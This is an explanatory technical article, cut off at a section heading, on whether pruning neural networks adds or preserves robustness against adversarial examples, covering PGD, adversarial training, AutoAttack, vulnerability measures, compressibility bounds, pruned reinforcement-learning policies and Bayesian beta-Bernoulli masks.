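# Pruning neural networks to resist adversarial examples: Bayesian learned masks and what they cost in robustness and computation

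## Adversarial examples, pruning masks and how each is measured

Pruning removes weights, or whole groups of weights, from a neural network. Engineers have used it since the late 1980s to make networks smaller while losing as little accuracy as possible. More recently, researchers have proposed pruning as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. They reason that an attack has to work through the features a network computes, so a network without the most easily distorted features may be harder to fool. Testing this idea requires definitions of the attack and of pruning, and a way to score the pruned network.

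Most of this research studies image classifiers. These networks take an image as a list of pixel values, compute a score for each class, and choose the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network's confidence in the correct class falls.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), credits Szegedy and colleagues with the term "adversarial examples" and says two groups independently discovered in 2013 that an attacker can compute such inputs from a model's gradients. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines them formally. Suppose a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c. Another image z is an adversarial example at x if the classifier gives its highest score for z to a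 class other than c, the distance between x and z is at most ε, and z is a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The limit ε is the perturbation budget.

The usual distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8. The other common distance, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one value leaves less of the budget for the others.

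By definition, an adversarial example is specific to one network. An image that fools the original network may not fool the pruned one, and vice versa, so a fair test has to generate new adversarial examples for the pruned network.

An attacker who knows the weights can find such images by turning training around: the weights stay fixed and the image changes so that the loss rises. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both attack and defence. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

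xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps, y is the correct label, θ stands for the network's weights and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and α is the step size. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. (The method climbs the loss; the word "descent" fits because this is the same as descending on its negative.)

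On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 scale. If the attack starts from a pixel value of 100 in the original image and the gradient always points upwards, four steps bring the value to 108. The fifth would bring it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. In practice the attack starts from a random point within the budget, because different starting points can lead to different adversarial examples. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size ε.

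### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that most increases the current network's loss. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even in that worst case. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Neural networks with common components such as ReLU units do not meet the theorem's conditions,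 and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

Because the maximum is approximate, a low training loss does not prove that no adversarial example exists. The evidence for adversarial training comes from its record under later attacks. When Croce and Hein attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with a stronger set of methods, the share of images it classified correctly fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Several other published defences fell below 1% in the same tests. By 2025, NIST counted adversarial training among three classes of defence that had proved resilient. The other two, randomised smoothing and formal verification, can certify that no adversarial example exists within some distance of an input. However, verification scales poorly to large networks, and smoothing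 certifies only part of the test inputs. Among defences without such certificates, *Contract And Conquer* (2026), a paper on attacks, still ranks adversarial training as the strongest.

Adversarial training still takes a lot of computation, because seven PGD steps require seven extra gradient computations for every weight update. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026) measured this drop in *VanillaBench* across 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. At ℓ∞ 8/255, 41 CIFAR-10 models had a conventionally trained counterpart of exactly the same architecture, and their accuracy on unaltered images was on average 7.92 percentage points lower than the counterpart's. The most robust model in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 list at that budget classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack.

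### Pruning as the choice of a mask

A mask is a list m of zeros and ones, one for each of the network's p parameters. Multiplying weights and mask entry by entry, written θ ⊙ m, sets some weights to zero and leaves the others as they were. Sparsity s is the share removed, so the network keeps at most k = p(1 − s) parameters, rounded down; at 90% sparsity a network of one million weights keeps 100,000. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial pruning*, a survey of the field, define pruning as the search for the mask that does least harm:

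minimise over m: Σᵢ L(θ ⊙ m, xᵢ, yᵢ), with at most k ones in m

The sum runs over the training images. No one can solve this problem exactly for a network of realistic size. Even with 100 weights, there are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10, and gradient descent cannot adjust a mask whose entries can only be zero or one. Pruning methods therefore look for approximate solutions. The simplest removes the weights of smallest magnitude. Some methods give each weight a continuous score, which gradient descent can adjust, and round the scores to zeros and ones at the end. Others add a penalty during training that shrinks weights towards zero.

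To prune for robustness, one replaces the loss on each clean image with the worst loss within the budget:

minimise over m: Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ ⊙ m, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ], with at most k ones in m

This makes the search harder because changing the mask changes the network, and with it possibly the worst δᵢ. Comparing two masks therefore means running an attack on each. The best mask can also differ from the best one for clean images, since a weight that contributes little on clean images may be important for classifying correctly under attack, and some weights that help on clean images may make the network easier to attack. Given the same trained weights, magnitude pruning removes the same ones whichever loss is used, so any robustness has to come from the training before and after pruning.

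The mask can act on single weights or on larger units. Unstructured pruning sets single weights to zero and leaves each layer's weight array the same size. Structured pruning removes whole channels, filters or neurons, which makes the layer smaller. A channel is one of the parallel feature maps computed by a convolutional layer, and removing it also removes every weight into and out of it. Sparsity figures for the two kinds of pruning can't be compared directly. If two successive layers each lose half their channels, only a quarter of the weights connecting them remain, so 50% sparsity in channels is 75% sparsity in those weights. Adversarial Neural Pruning with Vulnerability Suppression (ANP-VS), which Madaan, Shin and Hwang published in 2020, learns its mask over features, so its pruning is structured.

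Methods also differ in when they prune. Of the 26 robustness-oriented methods in the survey by Piras and colleagues, 15 prune after training. They train the dense network (the full network before pruning), apply the mask, and then fine-tune, which means training the remaining weights further to recover lost accuracy. Nearly all of these use adversarial training both before and after pruning. Some reach the target sparsity in one step and others over several rounds, but this choice makes a negligible difference in the comparisons the survey cites.

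Six methods prune before training. They build on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a dense network contains a small subnetwork that can match it when trained alone. Finding that subnetwork takes some preliminary training, so "before" means before the main run, which usually starts again from the initial weights or from new random ones. The remaining five methods prune during training. They update the mask m and the weights θ together, so the minimum in the formula above is taken over both.

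### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has tried to alter each image within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate, because an image counts as safe whenever the attack fails, even if a better attack might have succeeded.

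Mądry and colleagues' results show how much the choice of attack matters. Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. It was 64.2% when the attacker ran the 7-step attack on an independently trained copy and transferred the altered images. The budget matters as much. Croce and Hein measured the robust accuracy of a network called JEM-10 at 47.97% with a budget of 4/255 and 9.92% with 8/255. A robust accuracy is therefore almost uninformative unless the attack, the budget and the clean accuracy are reported with it. The clean accuracy is needed because a network that assigns every CIFAR-10 image to the same class scores 10% under any attack, since its answer never changes.

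An attack can also fail on a network that isn't robust. If the network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it often inflates measured robustness. Croce and Hein demonstrated it on a network by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant changed none of its answers but made PGD far more effective.

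AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's remedy. It is a fixed set of four attacks whose settings the tester does not tune:

1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss. It begins with large steps, halves the step size when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best image found so far.
2. APGD-T uses the same search but aims at one wrong class after another. Its loss compares differences between scores, and does not change when all the scores grow by the same factor.
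3. FAB-T looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
4. Square Attack alters random square patches and keeps the alterations that help. It reads only the network's scores and needs no gradient.

The attacks run in this order, each only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Accuracy under the full set can therefore be lower than under any single attack. For example, a network by Xiao and colleagues had 20.44% accuracy under its most damaging single attack and 18.50% under all four. For networks with a random component, Croce and Hein adapted the procedure and averaged the gradient over 20 computations before each APGD step.

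The standard version of AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one of 49 published models without random components. In 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. One network by Pang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under APGD-CE alone and 0% under APGD-T at the same budget.

How much the later attacks add depends on the network. In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack one attack at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Against three adversarially trained networks, the first two attacks accounted for almost every success. Against the fourth network, a sparse ResNet-18 whose defence relied on obscuring its gradients, the first three attacks succeeded on 75.6% of the images, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, raised the figure to 86.5%. A test that uses only gradients can therefore overstate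 the robustness of a pruned network. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and NIST recommends adding attacks that take the particular defence into account.

### Two claims about pruning

The claim that pruning *preserves* robustness is about compression. It holds if a pruned network, at a stated sparsity, keeps most of the dense network's robust accuracy under the same attack and budget. Piras and colleagues describe this as the goal of the methods they survey.

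The claim that pruning *adds* robustness is stronger than the claim that it preserves it. The pruned network must be more robust than a dense network that had equivalent adversarial training, because otherwise the training may explain the gain. If the dense network scores 50% under AutoAttack and the pruned one scores 49%, the result supports the claim that pruning preserves robustness but is evidence against the claim that it adds any.

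Mądry and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt the stronger claim that pruning adds robustness. As they enlarged their networks, the loss under attack fell. Very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to one class, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. Robust classification seems to need more capacity than ordinary classification, and pruning reduces capacity. For pruning to add robustness, the parts it removes would have to help the attacker more than they help the network.

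## Which internal features an attack distorts, and whether removing them helps

To decide what to prune, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, look for the latent features that help an attacker. Latent features are the outputs of single channels or neurons inside the network. An attack changes each pixel slightly, and every layer passes the change to the next. Some features amplify it, while others barely change. Madaan and colleagues conjecture that this distortion of latent features is the leading cause of wrong answers under attack. They reason that if any one layer suppressed the change completely, all later layers would compute the same values as for the clean image.

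### Measuring the distortion

Madaan and colleagues call the distortion of a feature its vulnerability. Let z_lk(x) be the output of feature k in layer l for a clean image x, and let x̃ be the adversarial version of that image. The vulnerability of the feature is

v_lk = average over (x, y) of | z_lk(x) − z_lk(x̃) |

If layer l has N_l features, its vulnerability is their mean:

v_l = (1/N_l) · Σₖ v_lk

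The vulnerability of the whole network is the mean over the L − 2 layers that come before the one computing the class scores:

V = (1/(L − 2)) · Σₗ v_l

Madaan and colleagues describe V as a sum, but their formulas divide by the number of features and layers, so a larger network does not score higher just because it is larger.

Suppose a layer has two channels whose outputs for a clean image are 1.0 and 2.0, and an attack changes them to 1.1 and 2.9. The distortions are 0.1 and 0.9, so the layer's vulnerability on this image, which is their average, is 0.5. If pruning removes the second channel, its output is zero for both the clean and attacked images, so its distortion is also zero. The layer's vulnerability drops to (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05.

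This calculation keeps the removed channel in the average. Madaan and colleagues reason the same way when they argue that sparsity lowers vulnerability by definition, because it sets the distortion of the removed features to zero. Averaging over only the surviving channels would give 0.1. With removed channels in the average, removing a channel cannot raise the layer's vulnerability as long as the layer receives the same inputs. Even removing the stable first channel lowers it from 0.5 to 0.45, and removing every channel would lower it to zero.

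### What the measure leaves out

Distortion does harm only if later layers respond to it. Suppose an attack distorts one channel by 0.1 and a second by 0.9, and a unit in the next layer gives them weights of 5 and 0.01. The first channel changes that unit's input by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and the second by 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the less distorted channel has about 56 times the effect. Removing the second channel cuts the measured vulnerability by 90% but reduces the disturbance in the next layer by less than 2%, from 0.509 to 0.5.

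Removing the first channel would cut the disturbance to 0.009, but that channel also supplies 5 of the unit's total input of 5.02 on the clean image. The feature that carries most of the attack can also carry most of the evidence for the right answer, and vulnerability measures neither contribution.

The measure also depends on the scale of a channel's output, which is arbitrary. A ReLU passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant. Suppose someone divides the second channel's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplies its outgoing weights by 10. The channel's outputs become 0.2 and 0.29, its distortion falls from 0.9 to 0.09, and the layer's vulnerability falls from 0.5 to 0.095. The next layer still receives the same contributions, so the network gives the same answer to every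 image and the same adversarial examples fool it.

Comparing the vulnerability of two networks makes sense only if their features have similar scales, which separately trained networks may not have. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) divides the change in a layer's features by the size of those features. Rescaling a whole layer doesn't affect this relative measure, but rescaling a single channel can.

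### Vulnerability against robust accuracy

Madaan and colleagues' results show how closely the measure tracks robustness. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, or about 7.7/255. The table lists, in order of vulnerability, the seven networks they compared with their own method, ANP-VS. Each figure is a mean over five runs. Bayesian pruning learns a probability of keeping each channel and removes channels whose probability is very low. In this comparison it learned from clean images only.

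| Network | Vulnerability | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training while pruning single weights (ADMM) | 0.034 | 47.37% | 78.15% |
| Ordinary training with Bayesian pruning | 0.037 | 14.30% | 92.91% |
| Adversarial training from a pretrained network | 0.041 | 52.25% | 87.50% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 0.045 | 52.08% | 80.33% |
| Adversarial training | 0.050 | 49.85% | 87.50% |
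| Ordinary training | 0.077 | 13.79% | 92.76% |
| Adversarially trained Bayesian network | 0.267 | 51.87% | 86.69% |

Robust accuracy does not fall steadily from the top row to the bottom, so vulnerability alone does not determine robustness. Bayesian pruning produced lower vulnerability than adversarial training (0.037 against 0.050), but its robust accuracy was 14.30%, compared with 49.85% for adversarial training. The adversarially trained Bayesian network, whose weights are random variables, had by far the highest vulnerability, yet its robust accuracy was 51.87%.

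Some of that network's distortion may come from its random weights rather than the attack, if the clean and altered images pass through it with different weights. But randomness can't explain a similar case on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Vulnerability was about nine times higher when adversarial training started from a pretrained network than when it started from scratch (0.412 versus 0.045), yet robust accuracy was nearly the same (88.26% versus 88.03%).

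Across the seven networks in the table, the rank correlation between low vulnerability and high robust accuracy is −0.04, which is practically zero. Including ANP-VS, which has the lowest vulnerability and highest robust accuracy of the eight, raises it to 0.31. Eight networks are too few to estimate a correlation well, but they show that low vulnerability does not guarantee robustness and high vulnerability does not rule it out. The measure may be more informative among networks with the same structure and training. Even there, however, adding a penalty that halved the vulnerability of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network raised its robust accuracy by less than two percentage points.

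### Ordinary Bayesian pruning under attack

Bayesian pruning on clean images removed most of the networks' units but barely changed their robustness. On CIFAR-10, it removed 76% of the units and changed robust accuracy from 13.79% to 14.30%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it removed 63% of the units, and robust accuracy went from 2.81% to 3.12%. On MNIST, it removed 83%, and robust accuracy was 0% before and after.

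Madaan and colleagues tried a second Bayesian method, the variational information bottleneck, which penalises redundant information passing from one layer to the next. It gave 12.28% on CIFAR-10 and 2.73% on CIFAR-100, both slightly below the unpruned network, and 5.66% on MNIST. These results give little support to the claim that pruning adds robustness. They are also a poor test of whether pruning preserves it, because the unpruned networks had so little robustness to begin with.

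Even 14% is probably too high. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy was 11.76% under 100 steps of PGD and 13.71% under 500 steps, although a longer attack should reduce accuracy at least as much. In Barsbey and colleagues' tests, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained without adversarial examples scored 0.2% at a budget of 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. The architectures differ, so the comparison is loose, but PGD probably missed some adversarial examples that a better attack would have found. A better attack would probably widen the gap between Bayesian pruning and adversarial training.

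Pruning also reduced vulnerability by less than removing the same number of units at random probably would have. Removing 76% of the units at random and leaving the rest unchanged would have cut vulnerability by about 76%, from 0.077 to 0.018, but it fell only to 0.037. This implies that the remaining units were about twice as distorted, on average, as those in the full network. The estimate is rough because it assumes that every layer lost the same share of its units, but it suggests that pruning on clean images does not selectively remove the distorted features. It keeps the features that help on clean images, and those may be easy to distort.

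Madaan and colleagues learned a mask this way with Bayesian pruning, froze it, and then trained the remaining weights adversarially. The resulting network had marginally higher robust accuracy than the dense network with adversarial training, but lower clean accuracy.

### The early dispute over sparsity

Researchers had already disagreed about whether sparsity alone makes a network more robust. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Guo and colleagues argued from theory and experiments that suitably higher sparsity does. The same year, Wang, Ding and colleagues concluded in a workshop submission, *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, that robustness decreases as sparsity increases.

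Guo and colleagues' theory concerned networks trained on clean images. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, restate the argument and extend it to adversarial training. It starts from the network's class scores. Let g_ŷ(x) be the score of the winning class and g_k(x) the score of another class k. Let L_k be the fastest rate at which the difference between the two scores can change near x, known as a local Lipschitz constant. Then no change δ can alter the answer as long as

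‖δ‖ ≤ min over k ≠ ŷ of ( g_ŷ(x) − g_k(x) ) / L_k

If the winning class leads by 2 and the lead can shrink by at most 10 per unit of distance, no change of size up to 0.2 can alter the prediction. The second step bounds L_k by the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. Smaller weights lower this bound, so pruning, which sets weights to zero, seems to help.

This argument has two gaps. First, pruning can reduce the lead as well as L_k. If it halves L_k from 10 to 5 but cuts the lead from 2 to 0.8, the safe distance shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16. Second, the theorem concerns the size of the weights, not how many are zero. Wang and colleagues connect the two by setting the norm's exponent to 0, which turns the norm into a count of non-zero weights, but their theorem covers only the exponents 2 and infinity. A network with few non-zero weights can still have large ones, particularly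 after retraining.

Their experiments gave mixed results. They trained dense networks with 10-step PGD at 8/255, pruned them with four methods at rates of 30%, 60% and 90%, retrained them adversarially, and tested them with 100-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, only 4 of 31 pruned networks had higher robust accuracy than the dense network. All four were ResNet-18s, and the largest gain was 0.52 percentage points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, 14 of 19 did better. The largest gain, from 14.43% to 17.26%, was with 90% of individual weights removed.

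The Tiny-ImageNet results are the best evidence in this early work that pruning can add robustness. But the pruned networks went through adversarial training both before and after pruning, and the second round may explain part of the gain. On CIFAR-10, most of the changes were small losses, which fits the weaker claim that pruning preserves robustness at moderate sparsity.

### Concentrating the weights in a few neurons

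Barsbey and colleagues ask a narrower question: what happens to robustness when a network becomes easy to prune in whole neurons? They call a list of numbers compressible if its few largest entries make up nearly all of it. Formally, let θ_k be the vector θ with everything except its k largest entries set to zero. Then θ is compressible to k entries with error η if

‖θ − θ_k‖ / ‖θ‖ ≤ η

To apply this to neurons, one sums the absolute weights in each row of a layer's weight matrix W, where each row holds one neuron's incoming weights. If the list of sums is compressible, a few neurons dominate the layer and the others can be removed with little effect. Barsbey and colleagues also apply the definition to the singular values of W, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input along different directions. A layer with a few dominant singular values is easy to replace with a smaller,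 low-rank one.

Their first theorem limits the sensitivity of a layer with h neurons:

‖W‖∞ ≤ (1 − η)/(1 − β) · (√(h·k_r) + h·η_r)/k · ‖W‖_F

On the left, ‖W‖∞ is the largest row sum, which is the most that any neuron's input can change when every incoming value changes by at most 1. On the right, ‖W‖_F measures the overall size of the weights as the square root of the sum of their squares. There are k dominant neurons, and β grows with the gap between the strongest and the weakest of these. The terms k_r and η_r describe how compressible the single weights within a row are. If ‖W‖_F stays fixed, the limit rises as k falls.

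For example, suppose a layer has four neurons, each with four incoming weights of 0.5. The overall size of the weights is 2 and every row sums to 2, so an attack that changes each incoming value by 0.1 moves a neuron by at most 0.2. If one neuron instead has four weights of 1 and the other twelve weights are zero, the overall size is still 2 and three neurons can be removed without loss, but the same attack can move the remaining neuron by 0.4. If that neuron had a single weight of 2 and three zeros, the attack could again move it by only 0.2. Zeros within a row can thus offset the harm from concentrating the weights in few rows, as the term k_r implies.

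A second theorem multiplies these limits over all layers and corrects the product for how well each layer's sensitive directions line up with those of the next. For a binary classifier, the loss under attack is then at most the clean loss plus a term proportional to the budget and this corrected product. The proof assumes fully connected ReLU layers without bias terms, all equally wide and equally compressible.

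A higher upper limit does not prove that a network is less robust, so the argument depends on experiments. In a small network on a two-class version of MNIST, the limit was about ten times too high, but it closely followed the measured gap between clean and adversarial loss (correlation 0.947). Barsbey and colleagues also compared two networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and the other made compressible by a penalty that favours a few dominant directions. On 100 images, attacks on the normal network spread across all 20 of its leading directions, while attacks on the compressible network concentrated on a few.

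The effect also appeared in larger networks. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained transformers with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero, then attacked them with APGD, the improved version of PGD used in AutoAttack, at a budget of 2/255. As the penalty grew from zero to its highest setting, the robust accuracy of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 fell from 38.3% to 11.1%, and its clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 82.9%. For a Swin Transformer on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, robust accuracy fell from 38.4% to 8.3% but clean accuracy only from 88.9% to 87.5%, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the result. Weak penalties did little harm. The vision transformer kept a robust accuracy of 36.9% at a twentieth of the highest setting.

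Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern with adversarial training at the usual budget of 8/255, and their ResNet-18 results held under the full AutoAttack. But most of these comparisons concern networks that are easy to prune but have not been pruned. When they removed filters from adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, the compressible network kept its accuracy much better than the baseline as pruning increased. It never exceeded the unpruned baseline in clean or robust accuracy. A designer who plans to prune heavily may still prefer the compressible network, but pruning showed no sign of adding robustness in this experiment.

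The standard form of the penalty, group lasso, raised robustness slightly at very low strength, probably because it also shrinks the weights overall. At higher strength, the harm from concentrating the weights outweighed this benefit. A penalty on individual weights could offset the damage from neuron-level compressibility, as the theorem predicts, but not the damage from dominant singular values.

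### A guarantee for pruned policies

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) reports what sounds like the opposite result for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. The learned network, called a policy, turns an observed state into probabilities for the possible actions. The attacker alters the observation by at most ε but does not change the true state of the environment.

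The value V of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. Pedley and colleagues limit the robustness gap, which is the value without an attack minus the value under the strongest possible attack:

gap ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε

Here α depends on γ and on the largest possible reward, and c depends on the type of policy. The theorem covers policies that choose from a fixed list of actions and policies that add normally distributed noise of fixed variance to a continuous action. L̃ is a product over the layers, like the one in Wang and colleagues' theorem. The factor for each layer is the smaller of ‖W‖_F and √(‖W‖₁·‖W‖∞), where ‖W‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute weights.

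In the proof, an attack that changes the observation by at most ε changes the policy network's output by at most L̃ε. This limits the change in the action probabilities, which limits the reward lost. Setting a weight to zero never raises either of the two norms, so pruning never raises L̃ or loosens the guaranteed limit on the gap.

This is weaker than the claim in the paper's title, because a limit on the gap can fall while the gap itself grows. Suppose two hidden units both copy a positive input s, and the output is the first minus 0.9 times the second. The output is then 0.1s, so a change of 1 in s moves it by 0.1. Pruning the second unit's output weight makes the output s, so the same change moves it by 1. The network is now ten times as sensitive, but L̃ has fallen from 1.90 to 1.41. The second unit had been cancelling most of the change that came through the first, and L̃ doesn't account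 for cancellation because it is a product of norms.

The limit can also be very loose, as Pedley and colleagues acknowledge. Their formula for α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward per step, or about 19,800 times that reward at the common discount factor of 0.99. The value always lies between −100 and +100 times that reward, so the gap is at most 200 times it. The guarantee is therefore informative only when c · L̃ · ε is below about 0.01.

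A policy can have a small robustness gap and still perform badly under attack. If all its weights are pruned, it ignores its observations, so an attacker can't affect it, but it is also useless. Pedley and colleagues account for this in a further theorem, which bounds the total shortfall under attack by the sum of three terms: the unpruned policy's shortfall without an attack, the performance lost through pruning, and the pruned policy's robustness gap. Pruning lowers the guaranteed limit on the gap but increases the performance loss, so the sum can rise or fall.

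The tests used three simulated robots that learn to move: Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Four attacks altered the robots' observations at every step, and each result was averaged over five training runs. On Hopper, robustness rose until about 40% of the weights had been removed, and then ordinary performance began to fall. HalfCheetah kept its ordinary performance until about 70% had been removed. On Walker2d, robustness rose at first but collapsed when more than 50% were removed, even though removing more weights from a given network can only lower L̃.

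At the best sparsity for each robot and pruning method, reward under attack was between 1.1 and 1.6 times that of the dense policy. The dense policy had also trained with a penalty for changing its actions when the observation changes, so the comparison was fair. On Hopper, pruning improved robustness with or without this penalty, which suggests that pruning has an effect of its own. However, Pedley and colleagues chose the best sparsity using the same performance measures they report, which makes the gains look somewhat larger. Pruning also helped less, and less consistently, against the attack that uses the policy's own value estimates to search for damaging observations. Even so, these results are better evidence that pruning adds robustness than the image experiments above, although they come from small networks on control tasks.

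### Why both results can hold

Pedley and colleagues' theorem concerns setting some of a trained network's weights to zero while leaving the others unchanged, whereas Barsbey and colleagues' theorem concerns concentrating weights of a fixed overall size in fewer neurons.

In the layer of four neurons, with all weights at 0.5, the overall size and the largest row sum are both 2. Deleting three neurons reduces the overall size to 1 but leaves the largest row sum at 2, so the layer is no more sensitive than before, as Pedley and colleagues argue. They state their theorem for single weights, but it also covers deleting a neuron, which sets a group of weights to zero. If training then enlarges the surviving weights until the overall size is 2 again, the largest row sum becomes 4. Barsbey and colleagues' result applies to this second stage. Pedley and colleagues also note that their guarantee holds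 only for fixed weights, and that training between pruning steps can make the weights grow.

A pruned network is therefore likely to lose robustness during fine-tuning. Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from an adversarially trained ResNet-18, then fine-tuned the remaining network. As they removed more filters, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, even when they fine-tuned with adversarial examples.

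The choice of what to prune can limit the damage. Barsbey and colleagues compared each of two structured methods for robust pruning, HARP and grouped kernel pruning, with a simpler way of pruning the same kind of network. Both methods produced networks with lower ‖W‖∞ than the simpler methods did, although neither explicitly controls that norm. Grouped kernel pruning involves no adversarial training, so its lower norms must come from how it selects and arranges the filters.

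## Treating the mask as a probability distribution: the beta-Bernoulli model

Since gradient descent cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones directly, Bayesian pruning learns the probability that each entry is one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed such a mask in *Adaptive Network Sparsification with Dependent Variational Beta-Bernoulli Dropout*. They wanted smaller networks and tested them only on clean images. Madaan and colleagues later trained the same kind of mask on adversarial examples to build ANP-VS.

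### From keep probabilities to a mask

Lee and colleagues describe how a masked layer with K channels could arise by chance:

W ~ Normal(0, λ)

π_k ~ Beta(α/K, 1), for each channel k

m_nk ~ Bernoulli(π_k), for each image n and channel k

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from", and W stands for the layer's weights. Each channel k has a keep probability π_k, which is the same for all images. For image n, the mask entry m_nk is 1 with probability π_k and 0 otherwise. It multiplies every weight of channel k, so a zero turns the whole channel off for that image. A channel with π_k = 0.9 is on for about nine images in ten. In a fully connected layer, each neuron has its own mask entry instead.

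The prior for the keep probability π_k, meaning the distribution assumed before seeing any data, is a beta distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. With c = α/K, its density is c·π^(c−1), and the chance that π_k falls below x is x^c. Lee and colleagues set c to 0.0001, so the chance that π_k is below 0.001 is 0.001^0.0001, or 99.93%, and the chance that it is above a half is about 7 in 100,000. Under this prior, a layer of 512 channels would have an average of only 0.05 channels on for any image. A channel stays only if the training data provide strong enough evidence for keeping it.

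The ratio α/K comes from the Indian buffet process, a model for data with an unknown number of underlying features. In that model α stays fixed while K grows without limit, and the average number of features per item approaches α. A neural network has a fixed number of channels, so Lee and colleagues fix the ratio instead. Channels in wide and narrow layers therefore have the same prior.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

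The posterior is the distribution that follows from combining the prior with the data. Bayes' rule gives it for the weights W, all the masks M and the keep probabilities π:

p(W, M, π | D) = p(D | W, M) · p(W, M, π) / p(D)

D is the training set. The numerator is easy to compute for any one combination of weights, masks and keep probabilities. The denominator is the average of p(D | W, M) over every combination the prior allows. A single layer of 512 channels has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible masks for each image, and each would need its own pass through the network. No computer can do this calculation, and no formula can replace it because the network has nonlinear layers.

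Variational inference approximates the posterior p by searching a family of simple distributions q, with adjustable parameters, for the member closest to p. The KL divergence measures how far q is from p by averaging log(q/p) over draws from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The KL divergence from q to the posterior also contains the unknown p(D), but the search can avoid it because of the identity

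log p(D) = L(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

where

L(q) = Σₙ E_q[ log p(yₙ | xₙ, mₙ, W) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The left side of the identity does not depend on q, so raising L(q) must bring q closer to the posterior. A computer can estimate both terms of L(q). The first is the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss, summed over the training images and averaged over random masks. The second is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior.

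Lee and colleagues use a simple q. It gives each weight a single value, which training adjusts in the ordinary way, and the normal prior on W only adds weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each keep probability π_k has a distribution with two learned parameters, a_k and b_k. Given π_k, the mask entry is one with probability π_k and zero otherwise, as in the prior. Because q and the prior share this conditional distribution, it cancels in the KL divergence, leaving one term per channel regardless of the number of training images.

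### Drawing a mask that gradient descent can adjust

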